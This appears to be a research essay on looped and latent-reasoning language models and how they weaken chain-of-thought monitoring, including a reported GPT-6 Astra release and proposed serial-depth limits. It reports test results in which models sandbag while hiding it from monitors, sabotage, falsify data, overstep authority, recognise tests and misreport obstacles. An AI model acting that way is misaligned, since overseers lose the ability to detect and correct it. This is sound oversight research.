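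The probes' high scores may also be weaker evidence about hidden reasoning than they seem, because a probe could score well by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about how the model used the hint. The hint is always correct, and by the end of the extra training the models nearly always follow it, so a case counts as hint-reliant almost exactly when the model would have got the question wrong on its own. The probe's best score on the common-sense questions was on the version with no intermediate reasoning, which is consistent with this explanation.

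Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, found a clear case of this problem in a looped model with only 2.3 million parameters. She trained the model on a task whose input leaked information about the reward, then trained probes on the vectors at every loop. All the probes scored 1.0, but so did probes on the model before this training and probes given only the embedded input. A single yes-or-no feature marking whether the leak was present scored 0.99. The perfect scores came from information in the question, so they revealed nothing about the model's reasoning.

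### Looping, depth or training

The studies agree that the task matters a great deal, and none of them shows that looping itself makes a model harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives the example of replacing a 120-layer model with two passes through 60 layers, which leaves the depth about the same. Nanbeige's two passes give it roughly the depth of an ordinary 44-layer model. Nanbeige also appears about as easy to monitor as an ordinary model, as one would expect if depth is what reduces monitorability.

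The Ouro results support depth as a cause of lower monitorability, since only the number of loops changed, but they don't support a rule that more depth always means less monitorability. With four loops, the smaller Ouro scored within or above the range of the six ordinary models on logic, science and engineering under the same concealment prompt. With eight, its science and engineering scores fell just below that range. This comparison is rough because the scores come from different subsets of questions, but it suggests that training can offset some of the effect of depth. A fixed limit on loops would be a poor guide to how much of a model's reasoning a monitor can read.

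Training remains the least understood of the three. The Ouro experiment held the weights fixed, so the model could not learn to use the extra loops in place of text. Ferreira and colleagues trained their models to rely on hints, but leave open whether latent models would still reveal this reliance after reinforcement learning. To separate the effects, researchers would need to train looped and ordinary models of equal depth on the same data, give both the same reinforcement learning, and test them before and after. If the gap appeared only after reinforcement learning, a developer would have to test for it again after each major change in training.

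### What small models can show about large ones

The Ouro experiment shows that, in a small model, extra hidden computation can reduce what a monitor detects while accuracy stays the same. That result holds whether or not Ouro otherwise resembles a frontier model, but it can't show whether the effect would occur in a model hundreds of times bigger, or how large it would be.

The tasks limit the evidence even more than the model sizes. The Illinois researchers left out MonitorBench's agent and coding tasks because they were too hard for current open looped models. They excluded Huginn from the main experiment because it rarely used the added information and did not reliably follow instructions. Hint tests cover only one influence on an answer. None of these studies tests whether a model can work out a long plan without writing it down. Even with eight loops, both Ouro models wrote several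 thousand tokens on the hardest tasks.

Small models may understate the problem. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* argues that initial training establishes natural-language reasoning so firmly that a model would probably need a lot of further training pressure to abandon it. Frontier developers can apply far more of that pressure than academic researchers. Redwood Research expects methods for reading internal states to become less effective as models get larger, so results from small models may overstate how well probes would work at scale. Scale could also make latent models easier to monitor in some ways, for example by making them more likely to explain themselves, but these experiments offer no evidence of that.

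Experts consulted by the UK AI Security Institute disagreed about whether architectures with hidden reasoning will become dominant, according to the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. It warns that such architectures "would severely weaken current monitoring if they emerged". It summarises *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the institute for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts, reviewed the literature and did their own analysis. The report argues that current oversight depends on features of today's models that developers may not preserve, such as reasoning and memories stored in text, and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. Redwood Research cites it for the claim that some changes of architecture could significantly reduce monitorability.

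The report is a reasoned forecast, so it cannot confirm the size of an effect that experiments have yet to measure, but it helps explain why a modest decline in a small model deserves attention. Taylor and colleagues consider methods for reading internal states too immature to compensate for losses elsewhere, so a developer could lose readable reasoning before it had a replacement. The first question in Taylor's own recommendations to researchers is which kinds of training degrade monitorability.

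### Whether such tests could give early warning

A developer could easily repeat the Ouro experiment on its own prototypes. Once a prototype can run with different numbers of loops, the developer only has to change that number and rerun the same tasks and monitor. Redwood Research proposes testing internal prototypes and also asks developers to share evidence about how monitorability varies with architecture and training, so that knowledge of a new design doesn't come only from models the public can use.

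One small prototype would be a poor basis for prediction, though. Ouro's two sizes differ by less than a factor of two, which is too narrow a range to extrapolate to a frontier model. A developer would need several prototypes of increasing size, each paired with an ordinary model trained on the same data. It would also have to train some of them with reinforcement learning, and include tasks that require long plans as soon as the prototypes could manage them. If monitorability fell further with each increase in size, the developer would have good reason to stop before the full run.

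A good result should count for less than a bad one. A small model may look easy to monitor because it lacks the skill to exploit its hidden computation, and a larger one may have that skill. A pass should therefore allow the developer to train the next size up and test again, while a clear decline should stop further scaling of that design until someone explains or repairs it. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that, in risk assessments generally, developers forecast whether the properties they rely on will still hold, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire".

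## GPT-6 Astra: recurrent depth in a released frontier model

The looped and latent models in those experiments had at most about four billion parameters, and nobody relied on them for real work. On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model two days later and reported a substantial drop in monitorability in its system card. Many readers blamed the looping. OpenAI denies that this is the cause, but nobody outside the company can check.

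### The report and the replies

Amir Efrati's report in The Information relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, thezvi quotes the report's main claims that the technique improved Astra's performance and that the model would reveal less of its thinking as a result. Efrati wrote that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but that people at OpenAI and other companies worried about developers taking the technique much further.

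Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reports. Greenblatt assumed from the article that the amount of looping was limited, and he mainly feared the next steps, in which a developer keeps adding hidden computation until the model reasons almost entirely in vectors. He had just helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July, and the investigators had depended heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

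Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, first responded with a string of expletives. His colleague Thomas Larsen said he had expected that if AI systems turned out to be misaligned, their chains of thought would at least provide plenty of evidence of it, making a sensible response from companies and governments more likely. Without the text, he expected the systems to be just as misaligned, but without that warning.

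Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Korbak and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had only asked developers to weigh such a decision and document it, so Adler's description overstates what the industry had agreed to. A fairer complaint is that OpenAI had not published an account of its decision when the story broke.

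Pachocki replied about four hours after the report. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent a race in which other developers gave up readable reasoning because they wrongly believed OpenAI already had. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker, but attributed this to causes other than architecture.

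The reply changed some minds. Larsen called it great news and concluded that the increase in opaque serial depth was minor. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but still saw a race to the bottom because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to set up an industry-wide standard with technical specifications. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that this was not the day a frontier lab trained a frontier-scale recurrent model, a day he said would be one of the darkest of the current era.

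The public evidence for each part of the story differs a good deal in quality.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | One unnamed source. Pachocki did not deny it, and Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, by name |
| Astra is not a neuralese model | Micah Carroll of OpenAI, by name |
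| The looping makes Astra reveal less | The unnamed source. OpenAI says any effect is not the main cause |
| Which layers repeat, and how many times | Nobody, publicly |

The use of recurrence is therefore close to confirmed, but the details remain unconfirmed. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. When Transformer asked for details at the time, OpenAI referred it to his post.

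### What the depth figure settles

If GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented number), Astra's longest chain of steps per token would be at most 200 layers long, whether OpenAI stacked 200 layers or ran 100 layers twice. A model of that depth still has to write down most of a long calculation, so this limit is good evidence that Astra doesn't reason in neuralese.

Pachocki's description reveals much less about how Astra differs from its predecessor. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and "within a factor of two" allows anything from half of GPT-4's depth to double. In the invented example, GPT-5.6 Sol could have a depth of 60 layers and Astra 180. Both would fit the description, even though the depth would have tripled between them. The ratio of Astra's depth to Sol's would be much more informative, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

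A doubling is not obviously harmless either. Doubling Ouro's loops made it much harder to monitor on some tasks, but Nanbeige's two passes did no visible harm, and Astra could resemble either model.

The figure also applies only to the models OpenAI had in September 2026, and Pachocki made no promise about later models in his post. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research worried that a company already using recurrence could increase it massively.

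### What the tests found

The OpenAI system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol using the monitorability suite of Guan and colleagues, with Sol as the monitor for both. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and so did a monitor that read everything. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra.

Some of that last gain is real. On two tests, Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint or opinion that had influenced them. On another test, in which the model carries out a secret side task, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding what it had done. OpenAI notes that Astra's intent to hide was no weaker.

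The gap in the chain of thought largely closed on three tests when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. This fits OpenAI's explanation that Astra's shorter and sometimes empty chains caused most of the decline. The gap remained on two other tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions in which the patient offers an opinion. In those tests, the researchers' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like independent grounds for them, a problem that longer chains would not fix.

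thezvi sees a pattern in which the decline is concentrated where the model has a reason to hide its thinking. This fits the destructive-actions test well. It's a reading of one chart, though, and he also points out that the tests differ in how much the model needs to write at all.

The results on controllability and on reasoning without text changed most. The card also includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

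| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 60.9% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Controllability (UK AISI) | 93% | 48% | not given |
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes | not given |

OpenAI reports controllability by chain length because longer chains are harder for a model to control. The 60.9% figure can therefore be compared with the other two in its row, but not with averages published for older models. thezvi argues that the figure understates the change, because Astra can solve the same problem in a shorter chain, which is easier to control.

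OpenAI also told the models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from monitoring. A specialised monitor that reads the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which sees the whole record, caught almost none from either model. That layer was already failing before Astra, so the new loss is in what the specialised monitor can detect.

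Sabotage was easier to detect. A monitor built for the sabotage test, with access to the full record, missed almost nothing. The production system sometimes failed to give Astra's sabotage the top priority that pages the security team. In one test, researchers told Astra to attack a planted target. Mentioning that a monitor would read its reasoning was enough to make Astra write less, and the text monitor caught fewer of the attacks. A monitor with the full record still caught all of them.

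Astra could not hide long reasoning when OpenAI tested it with secret mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. The full-record monitor noticed every time. As thezvi points out, the monitor was looking specifically for unrelated mathematics, which made it hard to evade. The result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch misconduct whose written working looks innocent, which is the weak point in Schulz's safety case.

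### The estimate of 8.6 times better odds

The newsletter Understanding AI cites "one independent test" in which Astra's odds of doing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times better than those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The newsletter does not name the testers in its text or describe the tasks.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds 8.6 times higher don't mean 8.6 times as many correct answers. If Fable 5.1 solved 10% of the tasks, its odds would be 1 to 9 and Astra's would be 8.6 to 9, a success rate of about 49%. If Fable 5.1 solved 50%, Astra would solve about 90%. Without the underlying rates, nobody can tell how large the practical gap is.

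The figure is easy to confuse with UK AISI's result, because 30.9 minutes divided by 3.6 is also about 8.6. But UK AISI compared Astra's time horizon with Sol's, while the independent test compared Astra's odds with Fable 5.1's. The match is probably a coincidence, and the two results should not count as confirmation of each other.

An independent test on different problems would still be useful support, because a lead of this size on fresh tasks would make leaked questions a less likely explanation for UK AISI's result. But without a public mode that switches reasoning off, an outside tester would have to get Astra to skip its reasoning in some other way, and the result could depend on whether Astra complied as well as on its ability.

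### The safety measures that improved

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports the loss of monitorability alongside several improvements. Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol, and its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in OpenAI's tests. It does better in conversations about self-harm and violence and follows age limits for teenagers more consistently.

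The most relevant improvement is that Astra oversteps its authority less often than Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model redo the final turn with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's for serious misconduct, meaning actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Flags for less serious misconduct also fell, from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

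A monitor produced these flags, and monitors detect less in Astra, so weaker detection could well explain part of the improvement. For it to explain the whole improvement, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching serious misconduct by Astra as by Sol, which seems unlikely because most such misconduct is visible in the actions.

Awareness of being tested makes the evidence harder to judge. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, which Claude Opus 4.6 had already shown is possible.

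Outside evaluators reported mixed results. In a simulated research task by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned that low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because testing time was short and the model often said it was being tested. Astra behaved worse than Sol in UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, completing an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express. When the researchers stated explicitly that anything not listed was off limits, the number fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

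I think Astra probably misbehaves less than Sol in ordinary coding work. The evidence is weaker for unusual situations, and weaker still for misconduct that looks like an honest mistake.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI doesn't dispute the drop in monitorability but argues that releasing Astra was justified, because alignment is the main protection against a model's misconduct and monitoring is an additional layer. It extended misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. This monitoring covers actions as well as reasoning, and OpenAI says it takes significant computing power. Inside the company, OpenAI added stricter isolation, encrypted the model's weights and required new alignment tests before staff could use Astra widely. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reports that the company had also paused some training in August,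 partly to make sure it could monitor its models.

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) explained the thinking behind this in *An Alien Mind*. Developers lack a good theory of how a model's training carries over to unfamiliar situations, so they have to check by observation. OpenAI's "primary bet" for doing so has been the chain of thought. If training judges only the results of the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in the reasoning itself. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid creating such an incentive, and secondarily to prevent rivals from copying it.

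He then gives three reasons why the bet is working less well, and recurrent depth is not one of them. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary between judged and unjudged text. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better initial training makes them much smarter even without written reasoning.

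Pachocki thinks the decline may be reversible, and hopes that a better understanding of how training objectives interact will make the text more revealing again. He also wants to combine it with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal activity, and with "confessions", a method for getting models to report their own misconduct. OpenAI likewise says in the system card that it remains committed to monitorability, but that this doesn't have to come through the chain of thought.

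In the essay, Pachocki considers defence against other dangerous AI systems the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly, but he warns against using it to excuse recklessness. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, and wants existing company frameworks to become widely mandated requirements that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

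The layered defence is reasonable for severe and visible harm. If an agent deletes a database, the monitor can detect the deletion, whatever the agent wrote beforehand. The defence is weaker for subtle harm. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does poor safety research, which looks, from its actions alone, like a model that isn't very good at it.

The layers also depend on each other, because OpenAI relies on Astra's alignment to compensate for weaker monitoring, but some of its evidence of alignment comes from monitoring. thezvi makes this objection about several of the card's alignment results. Pachocki, in his own essay, calls the ability to check alignment methods arguably even more important than the methods themselves, which supports the objection. OpenAI needs more evidence of alignment that doesn't depend on the chain of thought before it can use alignment to justify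 losing the chain of thought.

### Looping, capability or training

OpenAI has some evidence about why controllability rose. It increased as Astra's reinforcement learning went on, which had not happened with earlier models, and across several generations it rose together with what models can do without written reasoning. The company is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the rise. Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed about a month later along with two colleagues who had pressed the company on monitorability, attributed the overall drop to a jump in intelligence.

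This does not rule out looping as a cause. Looping should help a model reason without writing, and if models that do this better also control their text better, looping could raise controllability. OpenAI's correlation would look the same whether or not looping contributed.

General capability must explain some of the drop, because a smarter model can do more without writing out its reasoning, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. At the yearly doubling that Redwood Research found, UK AISI's 8.6-fold increase would take about three years, but Sol and Astra came out roughly two months apart. Astra was a bigger advance than two months would suggest, so thezvi allowed for its general ability and guessed that it should have reached 5 to 9 minutes, but it reached 30.9. His guess is informal and the 30.9 may be inflated, but the remaining gap is large.

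Training could fill that gap without any looping. thezvi notes that an OpenAI paper in March found that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, so something about the process seems to have changed. Pachocki's first reason, the mixing of judged and unjudged text, is one such explanation. Astra's training text may also contain many discussions of how companies monitor AI reasoning. Before Astra, Anthropic's models had much higher controllability than OpenAI's, and thezvi suggests this may be because Anthropic had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. If he is right, a training mistake alone can raise controllability to Astra's level.

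Outsiders can't choose between these explanations because they have access only to the finished model. They don't know how many loops it uses and can't switch its reasoning off. They normally see summaries instead of the raw chain of thought, and UK AISI found that up to 80% of those summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

OpenAI could answer much of the question by training pairs of smaller prototypes, one looped and one ordinary, on the same data and testing both early and late in reinforcement learning. It would have to compare versions that score equally well when they write out their reasoning. The table gives invented monitorability scores for one pair.

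| | Early in reinforcement learning | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Looped model | 0.74 | 0.55 |

In this example, looping causes a loss of only 0.01 at first. Over the course of training, the ordinary model loses 0.05 and the looped model loses 0.19. The extra 0.14 comes from combining looping with training, as one would expect if training taught the model to use its loops in place of text. A developer that tested the architecture only early in training would have declared it safe. There is also no single correct way to divide the loss between looping and training, because neither does much damage alone.

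Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would show the effect of capability. OpenAI has already studied how monitorability varies with reinforcement learning, initial training and the length of reasoning, and it could study looping in a similar way. Running Astra itself with different numbers of loops, as the Illinois researchers did with Ouro, would be quicker, but it works only if the model remains accurate when the number of loops changes.

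The cause of the drop matters for the choice of trigger, because a rule about architecture would have prevented most of it only if looping was the cause. thezvi considers capability the worst of the possible causes, because developers can remove a loop or correct a training mistake but will not stop making their models smarter.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Financial Express's summary, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes acted without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and accurately reporting what it had done.

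The decline continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring "in some tests", which is too vague to show whether the decline slowed or sped up. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal test of professional work while using 22% fewer output tokens. Customers pay for those tokens, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce them. If part of the reduction comes from shorter reasoning, monitors have less to read, whether or not the model uses additional loops.

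GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches its "High" level for AI self-improvement. One danger OpenAI considers at this level is that a model could corrupt the research behind later models through contributions that look like ordinary work. Monitors that see only a model's actions are poor at detecting this, so OpenAI had more need to read the model's written reasoning, which had become less reliable.

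OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after promising to limit any further loss of monitoring. The loss may have been within that limit, or OpenAI may have thought its new evidence of alignment was good enough to justify exceeding it. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has not published the limit.

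## A limit on unreadable serial computation: defining latent reasoning for a rule

Pachocki defended Astra by giving a rough figure for its depth, without saying whether it used loops. Depth is a sensible thing to argue about, because the presence of latent reasoning doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from an ordinary one. Every transformer reasons in vectors between tokens, so a rule against latent reasoning would ban every language model in use today.

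Narrower wordings also have problems. A ban on repeating layers would still allow a model with more separate layers, which can do at least as much hidden computation. A ban on passing vectors between tokens would cover ordinary attention, in which each token uses vectors from earlier ones. Oversight depends mainly on how many hidden steps a model can take in sequence before it produces something readable, so a rule needs a way to count those steps.

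### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind gave a formal definition in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, using an idea from the theory of circuits. A model can be represented as a circuit of tiny operations, each with at most two inputs. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output.

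Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding 8,192 numbers has a depth of 13, because each round halves the number of values left to add. Operations done in parallel don't add to the depth, so depth measures sequential steps, not total operations. The paper's example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. The first hidden layer contributes 2 steps, the second 4 and the output 3, for a total depth of 9.

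Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without a limit on size, a gigantic lookup table could give any answer in relatively few steps. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so researchers build a shallow one and report its depth as an upper bound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure opaque serial depth by marking the places where readable information comes out and finding the longest route between them. In an ordinary transformer, every token is such a place, so the longest route is a single forward pass. They calculated bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models: 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. They also published a calculator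 that does in seconds what can take hours by hand, but it overestimates by about 28%.

This number matters because, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some problems that a longer computation solves easily, including a general form of planning. A model with limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in one pass. But these theorems describe how depth has to grow as problems get bigger, so a regulator can't use them to determine whether 8,000 steps are safe and 80,000 are not.

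### What counts as a readable step

The definition still leaves a big decision about what to mark as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step in question, as monitorability tests do. The other is to look at what the training rewarded, since a model that learned to write by imitating people probably uses words as they do.

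Redwood Research turned the training approach into a fixed standard. It calls the result NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A step counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- **Origin:** the model first learned to produce this kind of output from material people can understand, which may include code and images as well as prose.
- **Vocabulary:** the developer has not added outputs that never had a human meaning. Coconut's vectors fail this condition, and so do invented tokens and blends of several tokens' embeddings.
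- **Use:** the developer has not modified the model to treat the words as a code for some other kind of data.

The standard also rules out backpropagation through the step. Backpropagation, the usual method of training a network, traces an error backward and adjusts everything that contributed to it. In ordinary training, it stops at the chosen token. If it continued through the token into the previous pass, it could gradually change the token into whatever signal was most useful to the next pass, regardless of its meaning.

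The condition about use closes a loophole. A developer could take a model that reasons in vectors, translate each vector into a long block of text, and translate the text back before the next pass. Every step would technically go through words. But if training had shaped the text to reconstruct the vectors, the text could be an arbitrary code, and Redwood counts such a model as fully opaque.

A developer can calculate NLS depth before training begins, because the standard depends only on the design, the training plan and the intended use. The drawback is that ordinary later training never changes that depth, even when it makes the model's text unreadable.

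For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers each vector contains), S is the number of tokens in the sequence, and the brackets mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from five long sums in each layer, four with roughly d terms and one with S terms. The 17 accounts for the rest of the depth.

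In a hypothetical model with 100 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) and a sequence of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. The whole model therefore has a depth of 8,600. The table shows how changes affect this figure.

| Invented model | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| 100 layers, one pass | 8,600 |
| Twice as many tokens | 8,700 |
| Twice the hidden size | 9,000 |
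| The whole stack run twice | 17,200 |
| 1,000 continuous-thought steps | 8,600,000 |

According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Running the invented stack twice gives a depth slightly above the open-model maximum, and running it for a thousand continuous thoughts gives a depth about 500 times that maximum.

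A latent-reasoning model can still have a low score. By the same formula, one pass through GPT-2 with sequences of 1,024 tokens has a depth of about 800, so Coconut's six vectors give it a depth of roughly 4,800. That is little more than half the depth of the invented model, which writes out all its longer reasoning. Coconut, the best-known latent-reasoning design, would pass a depth test easily at its original size, and the concern is what happens when a developer scales it up.

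The score also depends on the method used to calculate it. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood's detailed calculation gives 1,954, while Google's researchers got 4,490 by hand. Redwood lets one operation be any function of two 32-bit values, so it can combine steps that Google counts separately. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports that Google's calculator gives a depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary text-reasoning model. The same calculator gives only 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. A law that set a limit of 17,000 without naming a method could ban an ordinary model by accident. It would be safer to set the limit as a multiple of a named open model's depth and to use the same method for that model and the one being tested.

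### Whether a loop is worse than a deeper model

Under the formula, 100 layers run twice have the same depth as 200 separate layers. Some researchers conclude that people worry too much about loops. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model that runs twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. Its author guesses that the looped model is even slightly easier to monitor, because reusing the same layers restricts what it can compute. The experiment with Nanbeige, whose two passes did no visible harm, fits this view.

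In a reply quoted in the post, Ryan Greenblatt says a company may be able to release a model with few loops and increase the number later, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. An ordinary model has no such setting. He also wants to know whether the design makes it natural to use far more loops in the next training run.

The post's author largely agrees. Adding real layers makes all of training slower and more expensive, so developers have a reason to keep ordinary models shallow. But they can train a looped model cheaply with few loops and hope that it still works with more loops afterward, as Huginn did with up to 64.

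In Redwood's data on open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token). At that rate, doubling the depth comes with about 16 times as many active parameters and, under the scaling rule Redwood uses, about 256 times as much training computation. With computation growing fivefold a year, ordinary depth would rise by only about 22% a year and double every three to four years. By contrast, running the same layers twice doubles the depth at once, with no new parameters.

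Even if serial depth is easy to add, it isn't necessarily useful. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a survey of published looped models, which was compiled by an AI model and which the author had mostly not checked against the papers. It lists the largest looped model so far, Loopie, as having 20 billion parameters and using only two loops. In another experiment, plain looped models with 318 million parameters got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, though a modified version could be trained with up to 12. If this pattern holds for frontier models, the useful number of loops will be fairly low, and few developers will want hundreds.

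The equivalence argument is right about two finished models with the same depth, so a rule has no reason to penalize loops as such. But it shouldn't ignore them, because a looped model's depth may change after release. A rule should count the largest number of loops the model can use well after some fine-tuning, even if the company ships it with fewer. If the invented model runs two loops at release but still works with eight, the relevant depth is 68,800, not 17,200. Redwood treats the greatest depth in actual use as the most important figure and the greatest feasible depth as additional information. The feasible depth matters more for a rule that has to take effect before anyone increases the number of loops.

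### Hard cases

A definition has to work on real models as well as invented ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how it can go wrong. This open model reasons in ordinary text, but twice in each of its 61 layers it runs a routine that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 serial steps, for a total of 2 × 100 × 61 = 12,200. The routine handles only 16 numbers at a time and contains nothing the model has learned, so it can't carry out a hidden plan.

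Redwood Research admits that the high score is a flaw in its definition. A regulator could exempt long chains that have few inputs and no learned parameters, and a developer could show both without revealing much about its design. The alternative is to define larger basic operations so that the whole routine counts as one step, but a bigger table would bring the problem back.

Kimi-K3 is a less clear case. Some of its layers keep a running summary of the text and update it at every token, which resembles the recurrence a rule should stop. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that in classic recurrent networks the hidden chain gets longer with every token. But Kimi-K3's update has a simple mathematical form, so a computer can get the same result with a much shorter parallel calculation. The measure counts the depth of the shallowest circuit that gives the same result, so Kimi-K3's score rises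 only moderately. Redwood considers Kimi-K3 somewhat concerning, but less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking layers. The measure scores the two equally, so it is a little too strict on Kimi-K3. A ban on everything engineers call recurrent would be much stricter, and would also cover Mamba, an older design whose updates can be computed in parallel in the same way.

Experts disagree about text diffusion. DiffusionGemma fills a canvas with random tokens and then revises all of it up to 48 times. Each revision passes to the next both the current draft and a set of vectors that blend the embeddings of the most likely tokens. Redwood counts these blends as unreadable because nothing like them appeared in the model's original training on text, so it gives the design a high depth.

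*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* tested whether the vectors hide anything. When the researchers kept only the few most probable tokens in the blend at each position, the model did no worse on tests of coding, mathematics and science. When they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, more than 85% of these were recognisable guesses at the final text, even in the first revisions. DiffusionGemma also did about as well as the ordinary Gemma 4 on monitorability tests, although its chains of thought were shorter. It normally stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so its usual hidden depth is about a third of the maximum.

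On this evidence, a halt over DiffusionGemma would be a false alarm. The researchers don't extend that conclusion to later models, because it depends on a design feature that pushes the vectors toward real tokens. Heavy reinforcement learning could also make the vectors less readable.

Redwood's standard may be too lenient toward diffusion models that carry only tokens from one pass to the next. These models get a low score because each draft consists of words, but people may still find the drafts hard to follow. In one DiffusionGemma experiment, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the digit did not appear in the finished text. A monitor would have to save and read every draft to see such a step. Redwood considered allowing only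 a few new tokens per pass, which would exclude these models, but left this limit out of its main definition.

Depth can miss most of the hidden computation in a group of agents. Suppose 1,000 copies of the invented model each read a different file and send vectors to one more copy, which combines them. The longest hidden route goes through one reader and the combining copy, so the depth is about 17,200, the same as for one model that runs its stack twice. But the group has done roughly 1,000 times as much hidden work, and nobody can read the messages. The depth would become very large only if the agents sent vectors back and forth many times.

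Redwood Research acknowledges that agents could share parts of their stored internal states with little effect on depth. For such cases, it suggests also measuring the total computation by a group of models that exchange information without readable text. This measure would detect the 1,000 agents, but it also rises quickly as developers scale up ordinary models, so it is useful mainly for spotting enormous jumps.

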